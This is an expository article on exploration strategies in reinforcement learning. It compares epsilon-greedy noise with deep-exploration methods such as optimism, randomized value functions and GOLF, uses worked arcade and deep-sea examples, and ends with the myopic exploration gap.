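# Myopic and Deep Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: When Epsilon-Greedy Is Enough

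## Exploration in reinforcement learning: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment whose workings it does not know in advance, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists uses ranging from games and robot control to the fine-tuning of large language models.

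Most machine learning starts from an existing dataset, but a reinforcement learning agent has to produce its own data, and it learns only about the actions it takes. At every step it must choose between exploitation (taking the action that looks best on present evidence) and exploration (taking another action to find out what it is worth). The crudest way to explore, and a common one, is to take the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random action otherwise. In some problems, the number of trials this method needs grows exponentially with the length of the task, but in many others it works well. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, write that it is still unclear how much exploring more deliberately matters in practice, and in which domains.

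### Episodes, policies and values

The usual model is the episodic Markov decision process, in which each episode lasts H steps and H is called the horizon. At each step h, the agent observes a state x, chooses one of A actions, receives a reward r and moves to a new state x′. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the step, the current state and the chosen action, and the agent does not know them. There are T episodes, all starting from the same initial state. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) adds the convention that rewards are nonnegative and sum to at most 1 in an episode, so all values lie between 0 and 1.

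We use one small example throughout. A player starts each episode at the counter of an arcade and chooses left or right at each of two steps (H = 2). At the counter, left gives a reward of 0.6 and sends the player out to the street, where both actions give 0. Right gives 0 and leads to a back room with two slot machines. There, left plays a machine that always pays 0.5, and right plays one that pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The best plan is to choose right twice, for an average total reward of 0.75.

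A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Its value function Vₕ^π(x) is the expected reward from step h to the end of the episode when the agent starts in x and follows π. The Q-function Qₕ^π(x, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. For the policy that always goes left, the value at the counter is 0.6, and the Q-value of going right is 0.5, the return from entering the room and then playing the left machine.

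The optimal functions V⋆ and Q⋆ belong to the best policy. Anyone who knows the environment can compute them backwards from the last step:

Q⋆ₕ(x, a) = E[ r + max over a′ of Q⋆ₕ₊₁(x′, a′) ]

In the back room, Q⋆ is 0.5 for left and 0.75 for right. At the counter, it is therefore 0.6 for left and 0 + 0.75 = 0.75 for right.

A greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, define it for any function Q, which need not be a true value function. This matters because a learning agent has only estimates of the true values.

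The theory also often uses the occupancy measure μₕ^π(x, a), the probability that an agent following policy π is in state x and takes action a at step h. A player who flips a coin at every step plays the right machine with probability 1/4, while a player who always goes left never plays it. An agent gets data about a state and action only if their occupancy measure is above zero, and gets it quickly only if the measure is large.

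### Regret and sample complexity

Regret is the total reward that the agent loses, over all episodes, compared with the optimal policy:

Reg(T) = Σₜ [ V⋆₁(x₁) − V₁^πₜ(x₁) ], where πₜ is the policy that the agent plays in episode t

A player who takes the 0.6 every time loses 0.15 per episode, so the regret is 0.15T. The average loss per episode shrinks towards zero exactly when regret grows more slowly than T.

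Sample complexity is the number of episodes an agent needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within λ of the optimum. It does not count the reward lost during learning. Chen and colleagues convert a regret bound into a sample complexity bound by picking at random one of the T policies the agent played. The expected shortfall of that policy is Reg(T)/T. Ignoring constants, regret that grows as √T gives a near-optimal policy after about 1/λ² episodes, and regret that grows as T^(2/3) gives one after about 1/λ³.

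### How pure exploitation gets stuck

Suppose every episode starts in the back room, so that H = 1. A one-step problem with a single state is a multi-armed bandit, and Foster and Rakhlin use exactly these payouts to show why a greedy agent fails. The agent tries each machine once and from then on plays the one with the higher average. With probability 1/4, the right machine pays nothing on its first try. Its average is then 0 against the other machine's 0.5, so the agent never plays it again. Without new plays the average never changes, and the agent loses 1/4 per episode forever.

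The agent can also give up the better machine later, for example when a win followed by two blanks lowers its average to 1/3. If a win counts as +1 and a blank as −1, the agent gives up the better machine when the running total first drops below zero. For a machine that wins three times out of four, the chance that this ever happens is 1/3, provided the agent breaks ties at random. The expected regret therefore grows roughly as T/12.

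Outcomes vary widely around that average. In a bandit example in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the greedy rule loses nothing after the initial pulls with probability 0.81, but fails to find the best arm with probability at least 0.01. Because most runs look perfect, a handful of test runs can easily miss the few that never recover.

The failure is also one-sided. An agent that overrates a machine keeps playing it, and its estimate soon falls to the true value. But an agent that underrates a machine stops playing it, so it no longer collects the data that would correct the mistake.

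### Adding noise

The simplest repair is to force some variety. Let f be the agent's current estimate of Q⋆, and let π^f be the policy that is greedy for f. Dann and colleagues list three standard rules:

| Rule | Probability of action a in state x at step h |
|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 1 − ε + ε/A for the greedy action, ε/A for every other action |
| Softmax (also Boltzmann exploration) | proportional to exp(β · fₕ(x, a)) |
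| Gaussian noise | density proportional to exp(−(a − πₕ^f(x))² / 2σ²) |

After an unlucky first try in the back room, the estimates are 0.5 for the left machine and 0 for the right. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 then plays the right machine 5% of the time, and softmax with β = 5 plays it about 7.6% of the time. A larger β makes softmax greedier. When actions are numbers, such as the torque of a motor, exploration can add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the greedy action.

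In a bandit, epsilon-greedy fixes the lock-in, and Foster and Rakhlin derive its regret. By episode t, random plays alone have tried each arm about εt/A times, so the error of each estimate is of order √(A/(εt)). Over T episodes, these errors add about √(AT/ε) to the regret, and the random plays add at most εT. The two terms balance when ε is about (A/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order A^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The best possible rate is of order √(AT). Epsilon-greedy does worse because it keeps sampling arms that the data have already ruled out.

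All three rules share this weakness because their only input is the point estimate f. Suppose the estimates in the room are 0.5 for the left machine and 0.45 for the right. Each rule then plays the right machine equally often whether its estimate comes from 10 tries or 1,000. A method that measures uncertainty treats the two cases differently. The upper confidence bound algorithm, which Chen and colleagues describe for rewards with standard Gaussian noise, adds a bonus to each arm's average and plays the arm with the highest sum. The bonus is √(2 log(T²/δ)/N), where N is the number of times the arm has been tried and δ is a small permitted chance of error. For T = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, the bonus is about 2.0 after 10 tries and 0.2 after 1,000.

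When episodes have more than one step, the direct loss from epsilon-greedy noise is at most εHT, as Dann and colleagues note. The bound is often loose. In the arcade, a player whose greedy policy is already optimal loses about 0.02 per episode to noise with ε = 0.1, while the bound is 0.2. The agent loses more during the time the noise takes to correct a wrong estimate, and that time depends on how the agent learns from its data.

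### Learning values from past data

In a large problem no agent can keep a separate average for every state and action. It picks its estimate f from a class F of candidate functions instead, for example all those that a given neural network can represent. The algorithm that Dann and colleagues analyse is fitted Q-iteration with noise, which repeats the following before each episode:

1. Set the estimate for step H + 1 to zero.
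2. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1, choose the fₕ in the class that minimises the sum of (fₕ(x, a) − r − max over a′ of fₕ₊₁(x′, a′))² over all the transitions (x, a, r, x′) that the agent has recorded at step h.
3. Turn f into a policy with one of the noise rules, play one episode, and add its transitions to the data.

Each pass needs only ordinary least-squares regression. Methods with worst-case guarantees for general function classes require hard non-convex optimisation or sampling from complicated distributions, which partly explains why practitioners prefer to explore with random noise.

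Suppose the arcade player has tried everything once and the right-hand machine paid nothing. The regression gives values of 0.5 for the left-hand machine and 0 for the right-hand one. At the counter, it gives 0.6 for going left and 0 + max(0.5, 0) = 0.5 for going right. The greedy player therefore takes the 0.6 and never enters the room.

The Bellman error shows where this estimate is wrong. It is the difference between fₕ(x, a) and E[r + max over a′ of fₕ₊₁(x′, a′)], that is, between an estimate and the value that the next step's estimates imply for it. It is zero everywhere for Q⋆. For the player's f, it is zero at the counter, where the estimate of 0.5 for going right is 0.25 too low but agrees with the mistaken estimates for the room. The only nonzero error, −0.75, is at the right machine. Foster and Rakhlin prove that the value f predicts for its greedy policy, minus the value the policy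 achieves, equals the sum of the expected Bellman errors along the policy's own path. Here both values are 0.6, and nothing the greedy player observes can show that f is wrong.

The player can get the missing evidence only through random actions, which is slow. With ε = 0.1, the player must deviate at the counter (probability 0.05) and again in the room (0.05), which happens about once in 400 episodes. Each further deviation required multiplies the probability by another ε/A, where A is the number of actions. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses this effect in a test case called the deep-sea problem. The myopic exploration gap of Dann and colleagues measures how severe the effect is in a given problem.

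Their analysis also assumes that the class F satisfies realizability and completeness. Realizability means that F contains Q⋆. Completeness means that for every candidate fₕ₊₁, the class also contains, at step h, the function E[r + max over a′ of fₕ₊₁(x′, a′)]. The algorithm needs completeness because it builds its regression targets from its current estimates, so F must be able to fit those targets even when the estimates are wrong.

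Suppose that a class contains two candidates for the back room, the true values and the mistaken ones (0.5 and 0), but only the true values for the counter. The class is realizable because it contains the true values, but it is not complete. The mistaken candidate implies a value of 0.5 for going right at the counter, and the only candidate there has 0.75. Removing the mistaken candidate restores completeness, so adding candidates to a class can make it incomplete. A full table with a free entry for every state, action and step satisfies both assumptions.

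Realizability alone is too weak to guarantee low regret. Foster and Rakhlin present a result that for any number of states S and any horizon H, there are problems with two actions in which every algorithm, even one given a short list containing the true environment, has regret at least of order √(min(S, 2^H)·T) or T, whichever is smaller. A further assumption is needed, and completeness is a common choice, though it is hard to check for a neural network. Dann and colleagues also assume for simplicity that the regression finds the exact minimum, but their analysis tolerates small optimization errors.

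### Two uses of the word "myopic"

"Myopic exploration" has two meanings in the literature. Some papers use it for random noise around the greedy policy. Osband and colleagues call that "dithering" and reserve "myopic" for an agent that measures its uncertainty but values an action only for its reward and what it reveals immediately. Deep exploration, in their terms, also counts what an action makes it possible to learn later.

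The three behave differently in the arcade when the player knows where both actions at the counter lead but has never tried the machines and expects little from them. Going right gives no reward and no new information at that step, so a player who looks only one step ahead for information takes the 0.6. A player who dithers does the same, except when a random action occasionally sends them right. A deep explorer goes right into the room to try the machines.

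Dann and colleagues apply "myopic" to the noise rules themselves, and the word has that sense from here on.

| Behaviour | Osband and colleagues | Dann and colleagues | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise around the greedy policy, with no measure of uncertainty | dithering | myopic exploration | myopic exploration |
| Choosing an action for what it reveals immediately | myopic exploration | no separate term | one-step information seeking |
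| Choosing a sequence of actions because it leads to a place where something can be learned | deep exploration | strategic exploration | deep exploration |

A claim that exploration fails can mean different things for epsilon-greedy and one-step information seeking. Epsilon-greedy gives every action some probability in every state, so in a finite problem it eventually tries every action in every state that any policy can reach, though this may take a very long time. One-step information seeking, however, can stop exploring altogether.

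## Deep exploration: where random noise fails and what works instead

Osband and colleagues designed the deep-sea problem to show how noise and one-step information seeking both fail. A diver starts every episode in the top-left cell of an N × N grid. At each step she sinks one row and moves one column left or right (at the left edge, "left" takes her straight down), so an episode lasts N steps. Moving right from a cell on the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N, and moving left gives 0. A chest in the bottom-right cell holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and its contents are the same in every episode. If she reaches the chest, she opens it by choosing right once more.

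Each cell has two buttons, and which one means "right" varies from cell to cell. The diver knows the layout and the penalties, but not what the buttons do or what the chest holds, and she thinks treasure and a bomb are equally likely. She learns what both buttons in a cell do by pressing either one. The best plan is to go right N times if the chest holds treasure, for a total reward of 0.99, and to go left if it holds a bomb, for a reward of 0.

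### Random noise in the deep sea

A diver who misses one step to the right cannot make it up, because the episode has no spare steps. If she presses buttons at random, she opens the chest with probability 2^−N. For N = 10, that is 1 in 1,024. For N = 50, she needs 2^50 episodes on average, about 1.1 × 10^15, which would take 36 years at a million episodes per second. (Osband and colleagues write "over a quintillion", which is about a thousand times too many.)

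Epsilon-greedy does worse than coin flips. Once the diver has learned the buttons along the diagonal, her estimates favour left in all of those cells, because going right carries a small penalty and has never earned her a reward. To open the chest she must go right N times against her greedy policy, which happens with probability (ε/2)^N. For ε = 0.1 and N = 10, this is about 10^−13, ten billion times less likely than with coin flips. She finds the chest fastest with ε = 1, which is the same as flipping a coin for every move.

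Softmax opens the chest almost as often as choosing actions by coin flip would, because its action probabilities depend on the size of the difference between two estimates, here only 0.01/N. With β = 5 and N = 10, the diver goes right with probability 0.49875 in each cell and opens the chest about once in 1,050 episodes. Epsilon-greedy depends only on which estimate is higher, so a penalty of one thousandth of the treasure's value is enough to make the diver favor going left.

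### Learning times, method by method

Osband and colleagues compare six exploration methods on the deep sea problem. The middle column gives the growth rates from their table, and the last column shows the value of each rate at N = 50.

| Method | Expected episodes to learn the best policy | For N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | order N | about 26 |
| Pure exploitation | ∞ | ∞ |
| One-step information seeking | ∞ | ∞ |
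| Random noise | order 2^N | 10^15 with coin flips, 10^65 for epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 |
| Optimism | order N | about 26 |
| Randomized value functions | order N | about 50 |

The best possible diver goes right whenever she knows which button does that, and otherwise presses one at random. Each wrong press ends her chance for that episode but shows her which button goes right in that cell. She presses the wrong button in about half of the N cells.

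A diver who only exploits expects an average reward of 0 from the chest and a penalty on the way to it. After the first episode, she knows what the buttons in the starting cell do, so she always goes left there. She therefore opens the chest only if she happens to go right N times in the first episode. Osband and colleagues give her expected learning time as 2^N in their text and ∞ in their table. The table is correct for the diver they describe, because she has only one chance to open the chest, with probability 2^−N.

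Their text and table disagree in the same way about one-step information seeking, and again the table is correct. This diver values a press that reveals a cell's buttons. Once she knows the buttons in the starting cell, moving right from there incurs a penalty and reveals nothing at that step, so she stops as well.

An optimistic diver assumes that the chest holds treasure until she has seen otherwise, so she behaves exactly like the best possible diver. A diver with randomized value functions guesses before each episode whether the chest holds treasure or a bomb, with equal odds, and acts on that guess until the episode ends. She dives for the chest in about half of her episodes, so she needs about twice as many as the optimistic diver. Like dithering, her method is random, but she makes only one random choice per episode, while dithering makes a new one at every step and reaches the chest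 only if N of them lead toward it.

### Combination locks and chains

The deep sea has a penalty that pushes the agent the wrong way, but noise can fail without one. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) describes a combination lock that goes back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons in 1993. In each of the first H/2 steps, one of the A actions keeps the agent in a special state, and every other action removes it from that state for the rest of the episode. An agent still in the special state after H/2 steps can collect a reward of 1 at every remaining step. All other rewards are zero.

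Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values and, after each step, moves one entry towards the observed reward plus the highest value in the next state. If the table starts at zero, every entry stays at zero until the first success, even if the agent tries a nearly correct combination. All actions stay tied, so the agent chooses uniformly at random and opens the lock with probability at most A^(−H/2) per episode. With 4 actions and H = 40, that is at most about one episode in 10^12.

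*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) uses a chain of N states. The agent starts at the left end, the only reward is at the right end, and each episode has just enough steps to get there. Moves to the right fail with probability 1/N. Epsilon-greedy and softmax then need at least 2^(N−1) − 1 episodes on average to see the reward for the first time. The result holds for linear value estimates with any choice of features, so better features do not help an agent that has never seen a reward.

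A longer episode helps only if the greedy policy does not undo the agent's progress. In a chain of eleven states where every move succeeds and the episode has no time limit, an agent that moves left or right with equal probability needs 110 steps on average to get from the first state to the last. If the first state gives a tiny reward, the greedy action may be to move left in every state. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 then moves right 5% of the time and left 95%, and the same trip takes about 7 × 10^12 steps on average. Each additional state multiplies that time by about 19.

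### Optimism with visit counts

The lock defeats Q-learning partly because its table starts at zero, which makes an untried action look as bad as a useless one. Optimistic methods start from the opposite assumption. R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, is the simplest of them:

1. Count how often the agent has tried each action in each state.
2. Treat every pair of state and action with fewer than m tries as if it paid the maximum reward. For the other pairs, use the observed rewards and transitions.
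3. Compute the best policy for this partly imaginary environment, and play it.

The agent heads for the nearest state-action pair it hasn't tried enough, however many steps away, unless the known rewards are already as good as those it assumes for such pairs. In the deep sea, one try per pair is enough (m = 1) because the environment is deterministic. The agent can reach only N(N+1)/2 cells, with two actions in each. Every episode tries at least one new pair until none is worth trying, so even without knowing the layout, the agent needs at most N(N+1) episodes, or 2,550 for N = 50.

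R-MAX treats a pair as either known or unknown, whereas upper-confidence methods reduce their optimism gradually. Belomestny and colleagues describe upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), which estimates the transition probabilities from counts and adds a bonus of 2H√(ln(SAHT/δ)/n) to the reward of each pair. Here S is the number of states, n is the number of times the pair has been tried so far and δ is again the permitted chance of error. Before each episode, the algorithm uses the inflated rewards to compute the best policy backwards from the last step, capping all values at H, the largest total reward possible in an episode when each step gives at most 1.

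The bonus produces deep exploration because it is part of the reward. The backward computation carries it from a rarely visited state to the start of the episode, just as it would a real reward. An agent that considers only the information it would gain from its next step ignores a rarely visited state ten steps away.

The regret proof also relies on optimism. With high probability, the inflated value is at least the true optimal value in every state, so the regret in an episode is at most the value the agent predicted for its policy minus that policy's true value. This difference comes from the bonuses and estimation errors along the agent's path, which both shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried a state-action pair. Regret in an episode can therefore be large only if the agent passes through pairs it has rarely tried, which cannot happen often.

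UCBVI has to store a table of transition probabilities and plan with it. Jin and colleagues showed that Q-learning can do without one. Their version changes three things:

- Every entry in the table starts at H.
- The agent always takes the action with the highest entry, with no added noise.
- On the n-th try of a pair, the update moves the entry towards the reward plus the next state's value plus a bonus of order √(H³/n), with a step size of (H+1)/(H+n).

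In the deep sea, every unexplored cell then looks worth N. A cell keeps this value until the diver has tried both buttons in it, and the cells above stay attractive as long as they lead to a cell with an untried button. The overestimates disappear from the bottom row upwards, and the diver keeps trying new routes until they are gone.

The step size matters as much as the bonus. The more obvious choice, 1/n, would make an entry the plain average of all past targets, including early ones computed from values that were still far too high. The step size (H+1)/(H+n) gives most of the weight to roughly the latest 1/H of the tries. Each step of the episode can then enlarge the error by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H, and over H steps these factors multiply to less than 3. In earlier analyses, Q-learning needed a number of samples exponential in H.

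### Randomized value functions

Optimism is hard to combine with neural networks, since a network does not come with visit counts. Osband, Van Roy and Wen proposed randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which gets its exploration from noise in the training data. Russo (2019), in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, describes the version for finite problems. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

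1. It adds independent Gaussian noise with variance β to every reward in its recorded data.
2. It fits Q-values by least squares, from the last step back to the first, and pulls each entry towards a random starting value that also has variance β.
3. It plays the greedy policy for these Q-values until the episode ends.

For a state-action pair that the agent has tried n times, the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of √(β/(n+1)). With β = 1, the estimate varies by about 1 from episode to episode for an untried action and by about 0.1 for an action with 99 tries. Unlike epsilon-greedy noise, this noise shrinks where the agent has data, without an explicit bonus.

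In Deep Sea, the value estimate for the unopened chest keeps its full noise, while the noise in the estimates for frequently visited cells near the start shrinks. When the noise drawn for the chest is high enough, the backward regression carries that high value up the diagonal to the start, and the diver follows the diagonal down to the chest. Otherwise, she stays away for that episode, and new noise is drawn for the next one.

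The early analysis of RLSVI bounded its regret only on average over randomly drawn environments. Russo pointed out that hard problems might be extremely unlikely in such a draw, and proved a bound that holds for every finite problem. The main step of the proof is that the random value estimate in each episode has at least a constant probability (about 16% in Belomestny and colleagues' statement of the result) of overestimating the best policy's value. This is enough because an agent that is optimistic in one episode out of six explores nearly as well as one that is always optimistic.

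Later work has tightened the bound. RLSVI draws separate noise for each step, so high and low draws at different steps can cancel, and the algorithm needs large noise to compensate. Belomestny and colleagues describe a variant that draws a single random number z per episode and adds z times the local uncertainty to every reward. When z is positive, the agent is optimistic everywhere, much like UCBVI. This variant has the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, and clearly beat RLSVI in simulations.

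### Regret bounds and running costs

The table compares these methods on finite problems where the reward at each step is at most 1. The bounds leave out constants, logarithmic factors and terms that stop mattering for large T. Most of the original papers state their bounds in steps, and the table converts them to T episodes.

| Method | Regret over T episodes | Computation per step | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
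| Epsilon-greedy Q-learning on the combination lock | about H/2 per episode for the first A^(H/2) episodes | constant | SAH |
| Q-learning with the simple bonus | √(H⁵SAT) | constant | SAH |
| Q-learning with a variance-based bonus | √(H⁴SAT) | constant | SAH |
| UCBVI with a variance-based bonus | √(H³SAT) | S²A | S²AH |
| RLSVI (Russo's bound) | H³√(S³AT) | S²A | S²AH |
| RLSVI with one random number per episode | √(H³SAT) | S²A | S²AH |
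| Lower bound for any algorithm | √(H³SAT) | | |

The lower bound means that for every algorithm there is some problem on which its regret is at least this large. UCBVI matches the bound. Q-learning with the variance-based bonus is worse by a factor of √H, but it does no planning. On a problem with 2,500 states and two actions, UCBVI takes about 12.5 million operations per step, while Q-learning takes only a few. To get within λ of the optimum, Q-learning with the simple bonus needs on the order of H⁵SA/λ² episodes, and UCBVI needs on the order of H³SA/λ².

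These guarantees are polynomial, but the bounds can still be very large. In the deep sea, the step number gives the row, so the column can serve as the state and S = H = N. Q-learning with the simple bonus then comes within 0.5 of the optimum after about 8N⁶ episodes, which is about 10^11 for N = 50. Coin-flipping needs about 10^15 episodes at that size, but for N under about 34 it needs fewer than the Q-learning bound.

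The bounds are large because the bonuses must account for the worst possible randomness in rewards and transitions. For N = 50, the simple bonus drops below the treasure's value of 1 only after about 125,000 tries of the same action, even with its constant and logarithm set to 1. With the β in Russo's theorem, the noise on an untried action has a standard deviation above 5,000. R-MAX with m = 1 needs at most 2,550 episodes in total, but only because the deep sea is deterministic.

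### Optimism over a set of value functions

These guarantees weaken as the number of states S grows, and they mean little when the agent almost never sees the same state twice. Osband and colleagues discuss a workaround that replaces counts with a learned estimate of how unusual a state is. They argue that it works well only when states the estimate treats as similar are also similar for the task.

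GOLF, short for "global optimism based on local fitting", does without counts. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, introduced it as an optimistic version of the fitted Q-iteration described earlier. It works with a class F of candidate value functions. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. For each candidate f and each step h, it measures how well fₕ predicts the recorded values of r + max over a′ of fₕ₊₁(x′, a′), using the sum of squared errors.
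2. It keeps f only if, at every step, this error is at most β above the smallest error that any function in the class achieves on the same targets.
3. Among the remaining candidates, it picks the one that predicts the highest value at the start of the episode, and plays its greedy policy.

In the arcade, this corrects the mistake that kept the greedy player out of the back room. The player has tried everything once, and the right-hand machine paid nothing. Suppose the class contains both the true values and the mistaken ones, which fit this data perfectly. The true values predict 0.75 for a pull that paid 0, a squared error of 0.5625, so they stay in the set if β is larger than that. Their value at the counter is 0.75, higher than the mistaken values' 0.6, so the player goes back into the room and pulls the right-hand machine again.

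The method works because running a candidate's policy reveals when its prediction is too high. If the chosen candidate predicts a higher return than its policy achieves, the excess comes from Bellman errors along the path that policy takes. The episode therefore collects data where the candidate is wrong, and after enough such episodes the method discards the candidate.

Jin and colleagues proved that, for rewards that sum to at most 1, GOLF's regret is at most of order H√(dTβ). The threshold β grows only with the logarithm of |F|, the number of candidates in the class, and d is the Bellman-Eluder dimension, which limits how often a new policy can reveal an error that all earlier data missed. The number of states does not appear in the bound. About H²d·log|F|/λ² episodes are enough to get within λ of the optimum. The proof assumes realizability and completeness. An older algorithm, OLIVE,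 needs only realizability, but it takes more episodes and its regret is not guaranteed to grow more slowly than T.

Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, replaced GOLF's squared error with other loss functions, such as the log-loss. For problems stated in terms of costs, the main term of their regret bound shrinks when the best policy's cost is small, which is not possible with squared error. Their result reduces the number of episodes, but finding the most optimistic candidate remains just as hard.

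### Why the optimistic step is hard to compute

GOLF's guarantee bounds the number of episodes but not the computing time. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a class of 2^100 candidates contributes a factor of only about 69. Checking those candidates one by one would take about 10^30 evaluations. Jin and colleagues note that GOLF's optimistic step has no efficient implementation in general, and that OLIVE's is NP-hard in the worst case.

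Fitted Q-iteration with epsilon-greedy avoids the problem because it fixes the targets before each of its H regressions. GOLF has to choose the functions for all H steps together. Each fₕ₊₁ must fit its own data and also sets the targets that fₕ has to match. The maximum over actions inside those targets makes the search non-convex, even when every function is linear.

Bonuses run into a different problem, which Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) explain for linear Bellman completeness in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*. In this setting, value functions are linear in d known features, and a Bellman backup turns any linear function into another linear function. The usual bonus is not linear, because it depends on the features through a quadratic expression. Adding it to the reward puts the next regression target outside the linear class,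 and the guarantee no longer holds.

Some problems can be solved in a polynomial number of episodes but not in polynomial time, unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Kane, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved this limit on computation in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* for problems with deterministic transitions, a constant number of actions, and optimal value functions that are linear in known features. They turned a logical formula into an environment of this kind, so that finding a good policy means finding an assignment that makes the formula true.

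*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened this to a lower bound on running time that is exponential in the number of features and the horizon. The result assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, under which even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve the satisfiability problem. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) proves similar hardness under the same hypothesis when the values of every policy in a given set, not just the best policy, are linear in the features.

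These results do not settle the matter under GOLF's assumptions, which include completeness. They assume that certain value functions are linear, but not completeness, a much stronger condition. They are also worst-case results about environments built to encode logical puzzles.

### Efficient algorithms from 2025 and 2026

Recent work looks for conditions under which deep exploration needs few episodes and little computation. Mhammedi and colleagues gave an algorithm that achieves this under linear Bellman completeness when transitions are deterministic, even if rewards and starting states are random. It runs in polynomial time, whereas an earlier algorithm for this setting took time exponential in the number of actions. When there are many actions, the new algorithm needs only a routine that finds the best action for a given linear function.

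The method builds a small set of policies, one step of the episode at a time, so that the features these policies reach can be combined to give the features that any other policy reaches. It plays these policies to collect data and computes a good policy from the results, without using optimism. In the deep sea, this means finding a route to every cell in one row, then trying both buttons in each cell to get routes to the next row. This takes at most N(N+1) episodes, the same as R-MAX. As of July 2026, the paper describes the case with random transitions and many actions as open.

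*Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) also relies on deterministic transitions, but it assumes the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features. Earlier methods for this setting needed only a polynomial number of samples but had to solve intractable optimization problems.

*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows random transitions in low-rank problems, where the probability of moving to a state is the inner product of two unknown d-dimensional feature vectors, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. Earlier algorithms learned a model of the environment, added bonuses, and then computed the best policy for that model. With the best known method, this last step requires H regressions with errors of order A^(−2H), ignoring the dependence on the target accuracy. For H = 20 steps and A = 4 actions, the required error is about 10^−24.

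Their algorithm only evaluates its current policy in the learned model, with bonuses included and values capped. It then shifts the policy towards actions that score well, working from the last step back to the first. These regressions only need to be accurate to order 1/H², or 1/400 in the same example. The algorithm needs about H⁵d³A²·log|Θ|/λ² samples, where |Θ| is the number of candidate models. This improves on the best earlier bound by a factor of d, but is still far above the known lower bound of HdA/λ².

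*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) examines which kinds of regression exploration requires, and which are sufficient, in block problems. In these problems, the agent sees rich observations such as images, and each observation belongs to one of a small number of hidden states. Exploration requires regression that predicts a number from one observation, but this is not sufficient. Regression that predicts a number from a pair of observations is both necessary and sufficient, under a mild condition on the function class. It lets the agent learn how hidden states lead to one another, and so find policies that reach all of them.

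For low-rank problems, Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that one-observation regression is not enough, even if the agent can return to any state it has already seen. This is consistent with the result of Huang and colleagues, who assume a stronger kind of regression that must find nearly the best fit in the class for any data. The regression in Rohatgi and Foster's result has to work only when the data follow a function from the class.

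## The myopic exploration gap: definition and worked examples

Dann and colleagues introduced the myopic exploration gap α to distinguish problems where random noise is enough for exploration from those, like the deep sea, where it fails. The gap measures how easily noise around a greedy policy can reveal that a better policy exists. They prove that the number of episodes an agent spends on bad policies grows at most in proportion to 1/α², apart from factors for the horizon and the size of the function class. Ignoring those factors, the bound is about 100 episodes for a gap of 0.1 and 10^12 for a gap of 10^−6.

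### Two ways in which the size of a mistake misleads

Most theory measures how bad a policy is by how much reward it loses compared with the optimal one. A large loss is easier to detect than a small one, since it takes about 1/Δ² samples to detect that two average returns differ by Δ. When noise is the only form of exploration, the size of the loss can overstate or understate how easy it is to detect.

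The size of the loss alone can make the problem look too easy. Epsilon-greedy collects most of its data close to the greedy policy, so a large loss can go unnoticed if the better rewards lie many deviations away. The arcade player who always takes the 0.6 reward loses 0.15 per episode, but under epsilon-greedy only one episode in 400 contains a pull of the right-hand machine.

It can also make the problem look harder than it is. The agent needs only a better policy to discard its current one, and that policy may be much closer than the optimal one. Within a few dozen episodes, the agent may find a policy that differs in one action and earns slightly more reward, even if the optimal policy differs in ten actions.

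The myopic exploration gap α is the largest value of Δ/√c over all alternative policies π′, where Δ is the improvement of π′ over the greedy policy and c is the factor by which the exploration policy under-samples what π′ does. The square root makes 1/α² match the number of episodes needed. If learning takes about 1/Δ² informative episodes and only one in c is informative, the total is about c/Δ², which equals 1/α² for the π′ that attains the maximum.

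### The general formula

Let expl(f) be the policy that adds noise to π^f, the greedy policy for the current estimate f. Write V(π) for the expected return of a policy π from the start of the episode, and ℰₕf′ for the Bellman error of a candidate function f′ at step h. The myopic exploration gap of f is

α(f) = max over π′ and c ≥ 1 of [ V(π′) − V(π^f) ] / √c

where π′ ranges over the greedy policies of all functions in the class F, and c must satisfy two conditions for every f′ in F and every step h:

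- E[(ℰₕf′)²] under π′ ≤ c · E[(ℰₕf′)²] under expl(f)
- E[(ℰₕf′)²] under π^f ≤ c · E[(ℰₕf′)²] under expl(f)

The smallest c that attains the maximum is the myopic exploration radius.

The conditions involve Bellman errors because fitted Q-iteration makes the squared Bellman error small on the data that the noisy policies collected, though it guarantees nothing elsewhere. Dann and colleagues also prove that V(π′) − V(π^f) is at most the sum of f's expected Bellman errors along the path of π^f, minus the same sum along the path of π′. If f has small errors on both paths, π′ cannot be much better than π^f.

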